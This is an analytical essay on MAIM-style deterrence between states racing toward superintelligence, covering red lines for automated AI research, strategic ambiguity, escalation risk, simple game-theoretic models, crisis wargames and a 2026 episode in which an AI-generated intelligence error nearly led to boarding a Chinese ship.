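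It also argues that the threshold is too gradual, because AI models will speed up researchers' work smoothly, with no single day that stands out. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, would also cause problems. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so the line would forbid much ordinary progress. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be. They can also improve a model considerably after training it, so one that passed an inspection might cross the line later.

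Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid the circularity by threatening to sabotage any project that refuses inspectors, since everyone can see a refusal. But it would then have to be willing to attack a project that might be harmless, and its rival might doubt that it was willing.

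### At what percentage?

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published figures on the gradual change, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but worked fully autonomously on none of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026).

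If the red line is full autonomy, Anthropic had not crossed it, because the share of fully autonomous work was still zero. A rival government using that definition would have had no grounds for sabotage, even though the share of AI-led work rose by about 25 percentage points in six months.

A lower threshold would catch the change sooner, but it is hard to justify 26 per cent rather than 20 or 50. Whether the threshold had been crossed would also depend on what counts as leading. If Claude proposes an experiment and a researcher approves it after a quick look, either could be said to have led. Nor does the percentage show how much the remaining human work matters. The last 5 per cent might be paperwork or the judgement on which the whole project depends. And a company that knew a foreign government would attack at 50 per cent would have a strong reason to change its method of counting or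 stop publishing the figure.

Well-informed people can disagree even about a carefully defined threshold. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when its AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

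METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just investigated the question with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's central estimate at a doubling of the pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

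Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Nobody in these disagreements was trying to justify or avoid an attack, and they had far better evidence than a foreign intelligence service could expect. Anthropic had also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that other developers could not use it to speed up their own work. A Chinese official reading the report would have seen the conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

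### What outsiders can see

In his critique for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot observe a rival's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less money than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

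Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for spies to track, and to be spread across many organisations. At least a dozen American developers are working on frontier models, some at several sites. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. The rival may respond with disinformation to make its project look less advanced than it is.

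*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports part of this. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to disclose.

When information is poor, a hesitant government can always justify waiting for one more report, and the racing state knows this. But Arnold worries at least as much about a government that does not wait. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Each side might also strike early because it feared that the other was about to.

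The difficulty of seeing whether a rival has crossed a line is a strong argument against relying on sabotage but a weaker one against discretion, because a government needs the same information to enforce a fixed rule accurately. If it had bound itself to attack when chip stocks reached some level, the cloud computing service would have triggered the attack, and nobody could have delayed it to find out what the chips were for.

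### A risk may be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, which states can do through strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as well as precise red lines. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague. But they think governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it by discussing in detail how each would respond to particular developments. If those talks failed, the racing state would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

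Delaney lists the salami problem as one reason to doubt MAIM. The United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs without giving China an obvious occasion to intervene. He offers much the same replies as Hendrycks and Khoja. The United States would not need to know exactly when China would act in order to hold back somewhat, and China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

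Their examples vary in how well they support this. Hendrycks and Khoja credit America's vague hints of nuclear retaliation with protecting its power grid from cyberattack, but there may be other reasons nobody has brought the grid down. China and Russia would gain little from blacking out American cities in peacetime, and might prefer to save their access to the grid for a war. Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which fits the deterrence explanation, but Russia was already fighting there.

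The vague threat has not stopped smaller steps. In 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. A small chance of nuclear retaliation can easily outweigh the benefits of causing a blackout, but it may not outweigh the large gains a racing state expects from superintelligence.

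Hendrycks and Khoja also compare ambiguous red lines with the law, where words such as "reasonable" constrain people without a precise definition. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. This is a good argument against very precise thresholds, because if China announced that it would attack at 50 per cent, American companies could stop at 49.

But "reasonable" works in law partly because courts have applied it to thousands of cases and judges have to decide the cases they hear. A judge also risks very little by ruling against the defendant. A government deciding whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival has no precedents, can put off the decision, and could start a war by acting. The legal example therefore supports vagueness about where the line lies more than freedom to ignore a violation.

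Delaney's example is Russian aircraft in NATO airspace. No NATO member has published a threshold for shooting one down, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it were certain to go unpunished. That is probably right. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had spent only 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. In September 2025, however, three Russian fighters stayed over Estonia for about twelve minutes, and NATO aircraft only escorted them away. An uncertain response may well prevent large intrusions, but it evidently does not prevent all small ones.

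### Taiwan and Syria

American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case of strategic ambiguity. For decades the United States has generally declined to say whether it would fight if China invaded, although it sells Taiwan weapons. China has not invaded, perhaps because it fears American intervention, but an invasion across the Taiwan Strait would also be extremely difficult, and China's leaders may still hope to gain the island without a war. The ambiguity is also meant to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence in the belief that American forces would protect it, a purpose that has no counterpart in MAIM.

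MIRI identifies the implicit red line over Taiwan as the start of a large-scale attack, which would be much easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion. The United States is fairly clear about what would provoke a response and vague about what the response would be, whereas a threat against an AI project might be vague about both. Even with the clearer red line over Taiwan, China has continued to take smaller steps. Its military aircraft now routinely cross the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait that they seldom crossed before 2020.

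President Obama's red line in Syria was vague from the start. In August 2012 he said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used would change his calculations, but he did not say how many he meant or what he would do. Reports of small chemical attacks followed. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more military support to the opposition.

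Two months later, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus, and the American government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. He then accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a rival to learn from an early, mild response where the line is. In Syria, the leadership may also have learned to expect little punishment for crossing it. Nobody outside that leadership knows whether it reasoned this way, or even whether it ordered the August attack with the American threat in mind. Still, the sequence of events is close to what critics of discretion fear.

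The ending is more favourable to discretion. Under the threat of a strike, Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material that a few days of bombing could not have destroyed safely. The deal was incomplete, since Syria kept some of its capability and used sarin again in 2017, but a president bound to bomb could not have taken it. Discretion probably helped Obama in choosing how to respond, but not in deciding whether each small attack crossed his red line.

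### What a 30 per cent chance can do

An uncertain response can deter if the harm is large enough. In the original sabotage example, the racing state gained 10 from racing unopposed and lost only 5 from sabotage. A 30 per cent chance of sabotage would therefore not deter it, because the chance had to exceed two thirds.

Suppose instead that the response would leave the racing state 30 worse off, perhaps because it would extend to targets unrelated to AI. Racing would then bring 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, an average loss of 2. The racing state would stop, even though it would probably have got away with racing. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a response, the threat deters when

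*p* × loss > (1 − *p*) × gain.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, any chance above 25 per cent is enough.

Now suppose the racing state covers the same ground in ten steps, each worth 1. If it would still lose 30 from a response to any step, a chance of just over 3 per cent would deter it from taking that step. Dividing the race into smaller steps therefore does not automatically defeat the threat. It helps the racing state if the chance of a response falls faster than the value of each step, or if the response becomes less damaging too.

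| What the racing state does | Gain if nobody responds | Loss from a response | Chance of a response | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one leap | 10 | 30 | 30% | −2 |
| Takes a small step with a tenth of the leap's risk | 1 | 30 | 3% | +0.07 |
| Takes a small step that hardly anyone would fight over | 1 | 30 | 1% | +0.69 |
| Takes a small step that would draw only a small response | 1 | 3 | 10% | +0.60 |

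If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a response, the racing state has about a 90 per cent chance of completing all ten without one. It therefore has little reason to hold back from any single step, even though it could not have risked making the whole advance at once.

In principle, the size of the rival's latest step should not matter to the threatening state. Under the condition for unbound action, the state should attack once the total danger that sabotage would avert outweighs the downsides of attacking, however slowly that danger has grown. Salami tactics work because a leader who wants to risk a war must explain to colleagues, allies and voters why it has to happen now, which is hard when the latest step adds only slightly to what the rival was already doing.

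A long run of unanswered steps also makes the racing state less sure that its rival is resolute. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is resolute and would respond to any given step with a probability of 20 per cent, and that otherwise its rival would never respond. The first step then carries a 6 per cent chance of a response, which is enough to deter. But AI companies take many steps for commercial reasons without considering how a foreign government might react. After four steps with no response, the racing state would put the chance that its rival is resolute at only about 15 per cent. The fifth step would carry a 3 per cent chance of a response, just low enough for the state to accept.

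The risk fades in this way when it depends on the threatener's undisclosed choice, but it would not if it were truly outside the threatener's control. Delaney notes that the United States might underrate Chinese threats for a similar reason, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He thinks China could correct this by moving gradually up the escalation ladder. That would help if each response were clearly harsher than the last, but much less if China kept repeating the same mild one.

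### Whether, when and how

Freedom to choose how to respond weakens the threat least. Naming a method in advance would help the rival block it, and the government might later learn of a better option. For the threat to work, the racing state only has to expect that any response would hurt. The threat is weaker if the options include token gestures, as in Syria in June 2013, because the government can then claim to have responded without hurting the rival much.

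Freedom over when to respond weakens a threat of sabotage more than a threat of punishment. A government can impose sanctions a year after an offence and still hurt the offender. But in the earlier example of a project moving towards superintelligence, the chance that sabotage would stop it fell from 0.8 in the early stage to 0.1 in the late stage. A government that can wait indefinitely may therefore wait until sabotage is unlikely to work.

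Whether discretion makes a threat unbelievable depends on what the racing state believes its rival wants. If the threatening state is visibly frightened enough to attack without a binding commitment, it loses little credibility by keeping the option to stand aside. If its leaders would rather stand aside and the racing state knows it, the threat fails. If the racing state is unsure, the threat may deter an open dash for superintelligence but fail to stop a gradual advance.

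Without promising to attack, the threatening state could reduce this last problem by announcing that it will measure its rival's progress from a fixed date, so that tolerating one step does not make the next look normal. At Anthropic, the AI-led share rose by about four percentage points from month to month on average, but by August it had grown more than 25-fold since February. The threatening state would still need to get such figures and convince its rival that a large enough total increase would lead to more than another warning.

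## Can the danger of uncontrolled escalation do the deterring?

A racing state may doubt that its rival would choose a harsh response, yet still fear that a mild one would escalate out of control. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this fear. In the case of AI, the threatening state would use limited sabotage, which it is fairly willing to carry out, and each act would add a small risk of a war that neither government wants. The threat can work only if sabotaging a data centre really might lead to war.

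### How limited sabotage could get out of hand

The victim might misread the attacker's intentions. A data centre that trains AI models may also serve banks, hospitals or the armed forces, so an attack meant to ruin one training run could look like preparation for a general war. The victim may not believe the attacker's explanation, even if it is honest. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed outdated maps. China's government rejected the explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two countries did not come close to fighting.

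The victim might also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into computers at several American military bases, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. A government would have similar trouble identifying the cause of a failed training run. While training one of its Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. With nearly eight interruptions a day, engineers could easily overlook sabotage, or their government could mistake an ordinary fault for a rival's attack during a crisis.

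A third country might even encourage misattribution. Russia, for example, could sabotage an American project in the hope that Washington would blame China. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence does not depend on attribution, Washington would still have to identify the attacker to retaliate against the right country.

Sabotage can also damage far more than its target. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. In late February 2026 a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators blamed an overlooked analyst's note and computer systems that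 did not share information. A strike on a data centre could fail in the same way, and if it killed children, a government would find it very hard to treat the strike as a limited message.

Time pressure could lead the threatening state to skip the milder steps. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a side that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may see an existential threat and turn to extreme responses. In the earlier example of a project moving towards superintelligence, the chance that sabotage would stop it fell from 0.5 in the middle stage to 0.1 in the late stage. After one mild attack failed, a government might think it had no time for another.

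AI may leave leaders with even less time. In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices down about 9 per cent, and most of the way back up, in roughly half an hour. Some strategists fear "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to one another too quickly for commanders to intervene. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes this fear and a related one, that defence planners will follow AI recommendations they cannot examine. It also questions how well such claims have been tested.

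No cyberattack has yet started a war between major powers, which fits Borghard and Lonergan's argument that states are slow to escalate in cyberspace. But this record can't rule out a small risk. If every act of sabotage carried a 2 per cent risk of war, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that a hundred such acts caused no war. Past cyberattacks also rarely threatened anything that a government valued as much as it might value superintelligence.

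### Only the danger ahead deters

Suppose the racing state is five months from superintelligence, and the threatening state carries out one round of sabotage a month, each with a 2 per cent risk of war. To isolate the effect of that risk, assume the sabotage does no lasting damage. As before, the racing state gains 10 if it finishes and loses 100 in a war. The formula from Powell's model implies that it would accept up to about a 9 per cent risk of war.

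The chance of getting through all five rounds without a war is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent. That leaves a 9.6 per cent risk of war, just above the racing state's limit, so the state is better off stopping before the first round. But suppose the state has already gone through one round, perhaps because its leaders underestimated the danger or because the sabotage began after the race.

| Rounds survived | Rounds ahead | Risk of war ahead | Average result of racing on |
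|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.6% | −0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.8% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.9% | +3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0% | +5.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0% | +7.8 |

After one round the remaining risk is only 7.8 per cent, which the racing state will accept. It has already run the first round's 2 per cent risk, and stopping now would not undo that. Each round it survives gives it more reason to continue, so a danger that might have prevented the race can't stop it once it is under way. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because states and companies are already developing more powerful AI.

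To keep up the pressure, the threatening state would have to make the sabotage more dangerous as the project neared completion. The last round alone would need a risk of war above 9 per cent. A state that would lose only 6 by standing aside would not run that risk, because it would lose 9 on average from the danger of war, but a state that would lose 20 might. So the method still depends on how much the threatening state would lose by standing aside, even though it never has to choose war.

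The danger ahead shrinks in this example because the racing state knows how close it is to finishing. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding at the end of each round. It would still need five rounds on average if nothing interrupted it, but the total risk ahead would stay at about 9.3 per cent however many rounds it had survived. Uncertainty about how much work remains therefore helps the threatening state. That uncertainty may not last, because developers test their models closely and can often tell that they are making progress.

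The racing state's expected gain matters even more. If it expected to gain 50 from superintelligence instead of 10, it would accept a risk of up to one in three. At 2 per cent per round, the cumulative risk would exceed that only in the 21st round. People who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance should therefore expect small risks of war to have little effect on a state that is close to building it.

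### Noticing the danger and escaping it

A danger can deter a state only if that state notices it. If the racing state mistakes sabotage for faulty hardware, the sabotage doesn't deter it, but it may still discover the truth later and retaliate against the threatening state.

Complying must also be the racing state's only way to escape the danger. Schelling's roulette box keeps spinning until the enemy gives way, but a racing state can hope to end the contest by winning it. Mazarr noted that it could prevent the attack by finishing before its rival struck, so it has a reason to hurry. In the example, cutting the work from five rounds to four reduces the risk to 7.8 per cent, which makes racing worthwhile. Safety testing might be the easiest work to cut.

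Hendrycks and Khoja argue, by contrast, that a racing state would slow down to protect its project. Both effects are plausible. A state that expects years of work has time to strengthen its defences, but one that thinks it is a few months from finishing may prefer to speed up.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of miscalculation lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, so moving faster might add stability. The example partly supports this, because fewer rounds mean fewer chances for a war to start. But shortening the dangerous period also weakens the threat, and reaching AGI sooner is safer only if the resulting AI is under control.

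Finishing first might not end the contest. Delaney points out that there is no discrete threshold that makes a state supreme if it reaches superintelligence a week early. The outcome depends on how far ahead it is. A state that expected to win narrowly and then face more sabotage would have less reason to hurry.

Finally, the racing state has to see that stopping would make it safer. The threatening state may have hidden malware in the racing state's networks, and the racing state can't easily check that all of it is gone. The threatening state also can't easily tell whether the racing state has stopped, so it might continue the sabotage anyway.

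Even a small risk of war that remains after stopping can matter when the choice between racing and stopping is close. Racing through all five rounds brought an average loss of about 0.6. Stopping would bring the racing state the same average loss if it left a 0.12 per cent risk of war in each of those five months. If the risk were any higher, the state would do better to race.

### A hair trigger

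In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that such a standoff would be much too dangerous. Nobody would know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point, so each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They warn that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

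Schelling described the underlying problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Similarly, a racing state that expected a missile strike on its data centres could try to destroy the missiles before launch, and the threatening state, knowing this, would have a reason to fire them sooner.

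This kind of danger deters poorly. The householder can't make himself safe by standing still, because the burglar may shoot him anyway. Similarly, a racing state that paused its project would not remove its rival's fear of a first strike, and might become more vulnerable to one itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They think a clearer escalation ladder, inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger by helping each side understand what the other was doing.

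They are right that the race is dangerous. RAND's own Frelinger and Mueller similarly consider an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage a serious security risk for the United States.

But the reply leaves out the possibility that states could agree to talks and inspections without announcing that they are ready to attack each other's data centres. The announcement might make those talks more urgent, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, or it might lead each side to prepare for a first strike. How frightened a government would be without the announcement also depends on what it thinks it would lose, and Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race from conquest.

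### Does a clearer ladder remove the fear?

Talks can reduce misunderstanding. If both sides have agreed that disabling a single training cluster is a warning, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. But talks can't prevent malware from spreading or a third country from interfering. Suppose misunderstanding accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the 2 per cent risk in each round, and other accidents for the remaining 0.8. If talks removed all the misunderstanding, five rounds would carry a total risk of 3.9 per cent, and the racing state would no longer have enough reason to stop.

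Clarifying the ladder can make war more or less likely, depending on how well the larger risk deterred. If a 9.6 per cent risk of war would certainly have stopped the racing state, clarifying the ladder raises the chance of war from zero to 3.9 per cent. If the state would have raced anyway, clarifying the ladder lowers the chance from 9.6 to 3.9 per cent. The clearer ladder makes war less likely if the chance of racing under the vaguer one was above about 41 per cent. This comparison leaves out any harm from the superintelligence itself.

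Strategists call a version of this problem the stability–instability paradox and usually trace it to a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Each side may be more willing to start a small conflict if both are confident that it won't lead to nuclear war. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil. Scholars still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders were relying on nuclear weapons to keep that war small.

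A clear ladder could also deter by convincing the racing state that a particular step will be met with severe sabotage. But the threat would then depend on the threatening state's choice rather than on chance, and the racing state would have to believe that its rival would choose to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend both a clearer escalation ladder and some strategic ambiguity, which conflict less than they seem to. Governments could agree on how to recognise a warning and which targets to leave alone, such as hospitals and nuclear command systems, while leaving open how far they would go if warnings failed. That would prevent some of the misunderstandings that could start a war. Some fear would remain, since no agreement could guarantee that a fight involving missiles would stay under control. But the racing state would probably feel that fear only once the two sides were much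 closer to war.

### What players do in simulated crises

Researchers use games because they can't run this experiment with real governments. RAND has built a series of exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads players through what has happened in an AI crisis and how the United States should respond. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen players per run.

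*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage urged more aggressive responses and were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Powell's formula would predict this, because a player who thinks more is at stake should accept more risk. Bypassing normal procedures also makes mistakes more likely, so the same belief could raise both the danger and the players' willingness to accept it.

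The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about China developing AGI, in which players took the roles of the CIA, the State Department and China's government, among others. The players struggled to verify intelligence and to decide what response would be proportionate. A real government choosing its first act of sabotage would have the same problems and limited time to discuss them.

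TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The danger had spread to a different dispute even though nobody had attacked a data centre. This is plausible, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the moderator chose that consequence, so the game is evidence of what its designers expected.

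All these exercises share a limit as tests of whether uncontrolled risk deters. They can show how players reason about a danger, but a moderator or a set of rules decides how large it is, and nobody dies if the players get it wrong. Players may therefore be bolder than real leaders. The finding about first-mover beliefs is probably more reliable, because it compares players who all faced the same artificial conditions.

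### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a mistake involving AI. An intelligence report circulating across the US military said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme in the Middle East. The CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

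*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more of CNN's account, which relied on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format seems to have made it look more reliable than it was. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

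One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. Both claims skip several steps. China would have had to respond with force to the boarding of one ship, and the United States would have had to escalate in turn.

A fairly close precedent dates from 1993, when the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff lasting weeks, inspectors searched the ship by agreement in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The incident shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. The 2026 episode was more dangerous because the boarding would have been an armed operation in the middle of a war.

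AI may make such mistakes harder to catch. Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results, and even relied on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". In the case of the ship, officials checked only after the operation had begun.

Signs that the episode made the United States more cautious are hard to find. On 31 August the Pentagon added two more chatbots to its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Schuler says that in September the military and intelligence agencies still had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Even before the episode, oversight was thin. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February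 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon may have tightened its procedures in secret, but it did not respond to CNN's questions, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported no immediate comment from Central Command, which runs American operations in the region.

The evidence from China is just as thin. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese academic calling for mechanisms to keep technical failures from turning into security crises. It reports no response from the Chinese government. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents the same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the ship was the reason.

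None of the reports suggests that China's leaders knew in the spring how close American forces had come to boarding the ship. If they did not know, the danger could not have influenced them at the time, however serious it was. They could take it into account after September, but they could learn little from one leaked story about how often such mistakes happen or how many the Americans catch.

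## What happens if both sides bind themselves, and what must each promise?

A racing state can also bind itself, by publicly pledging severe retaliation for any sabotage of its AI project. Delaney thinks such a pledge by the United States would make China less likely to attack, by giving it more reason to fear escalation. He recommends the pledge to anyone who would rather see the United States race to superintelligence than accept a standoff enforced by sabotage.

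The pledge can work even if the threatening state largely doubts it. In the middle stage of the earlier example, sabotage averted an expected loss of 20 and carried an expected loss of 12, so an unbound government attacked. Suppose the racing state now pledges retaliation that would do the threatening state a further 40 units of harm. If the threatening state sees a 25 per cent chance that the racing state would keep its pledge, the expected loss from sabotage rises by 10, to 22, and the threatening state holds back. Any chance above 20 per cent is enough to deter it.

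However, the racing state would have less reason to keep its pledge to retaliate than the threatening state has to carry out sabotage, because retaliation can't restore a ruined training run and might at most discourage the next attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that retaliating in kind would probably not be enough, because a government that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. The racing state therefore has to threaten something its rival values more, and the rival may doubt that it would carry out such a threat.

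Mueller mentions that a racing state could make the pledge more believable by putting AI facilities near civilian populations, so that an attack on the facilities looks more likely to escalate. The state would then be endangering its own citizens to deter an attack. MAIM's proponents want data centres far from cities to make such escalation less likely.

Threatening to retaliate also does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The pledge would therefore deter missile strikes better than secret malware, and might push the threatening state towards the kinds of sabotage least likely to stop a project.

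### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into three approaches. A state can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation so that its rival would lose more than it gained by attacking, or reassure its rival so that the rival sees less need to attack.

Protection deters an attack only if the attacker would expect a substantial loss from attacking. In the middle stage, malware with a 5 per cent chance of stopping the project would avert a loss of 2 on average. If the expected loss from using it were only 1, the threatening state would try it despite the excellent defences. For Mueller, protection also includes striking first at the weapons a rival might use, although this could start the war the state was trying to avoid.

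Reassurance matters because a government compares attacking with what it expects if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of desperation. China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race. The United States could try to improve China's prospects by sharing technology, opening its projects to outside scrutiny, or even leaving its AI infrastructure exposed to attack.

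These approaches can conflict. A state can't make its data centres both as safe and as exposed as possible. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it more capable of attacking, and weapons suited to retaliation can usually be used to strike first as well. Mueller sees fewer conflicts in getting better at identifying attackers, or in defences with little offensive use. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI would do for its armed forces. This may be difficult, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and are heard more widely than the government.

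### When both pledges hold

In Schelling's examples, one side usually commits itself while the other remains free to give way. If both commit at about the same time, neither may be able to retreat. The economist Vincent Crawford modelled this problem formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) and showed that attempts at commitment can produce a deadlock that neither side wants.

Dutta (2011) gives a simple version of the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Two players must divide a prize, and each announces a demand. If the demands add up to more than the prize, each player privately learns whether its own commitment is binding. If it is, the player would lose more by backing down than the whole prize is worth. If not, it can back down without penalty. Each player then either holds out or accepts what the other has offered, and if both hold out, both get nothing.

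Suppose the prize is worth 100, each government demands 70, and each pledge takes hold with probability one half, independently of the other.

| Whose pledge takes hold | Chance | Government A gets | Government B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 25% | 70 | 30 |
| Only B's | 25% | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A government whose pledge has not taken hold does better to give way, which brings 30 or 50, an average of 40, than to bluff, which brings 70 or nothing, an average of 35. Giving way from the start would bring only 30, less than the 37.5 it can expect from making a pledge. Each government therefore makes a pledge if it expects the other to, although both would have done better to split the prize evenly.

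If each pledge takes hold with probability *q*, the chance of deadlock is *q*², which is 1 per cent if pledges hold one time in ten and 81 per cent if they hold nine times in ten. But Crawford showed that if pledges seldom take hold, every equilibrium includes some risk of deadlock. In Dutta's version, this is true whenever *q* is below one half. A government has little to fear from a rival's pledge that will probably fail, so it is tempted to make its own.

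Squaring *q* also assumes that the two pledges hold or fail independently. If one crisis angered the public in both countries and bound both leaders at once, a *q* of one half would lead to deadlock half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

Dutta also finds conditions under which the two sides avoid deadlock. In real disputes, the penalty for backing down can be small, moderate or large, and both sides may learn roughly what it is before they decide. In 2011, for example, the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Polls and rallies soon showed that Hazare would lose much more support by giving way than the government would, and the government backed down. When penalties vary and both sides learn them before deciding, a greedier demand makes it harder for the other side to concede, so each side has a reason to ask for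 less. Deadlock then disappears from the model if both sides face the same penalty, or if large penalties are likely enough.

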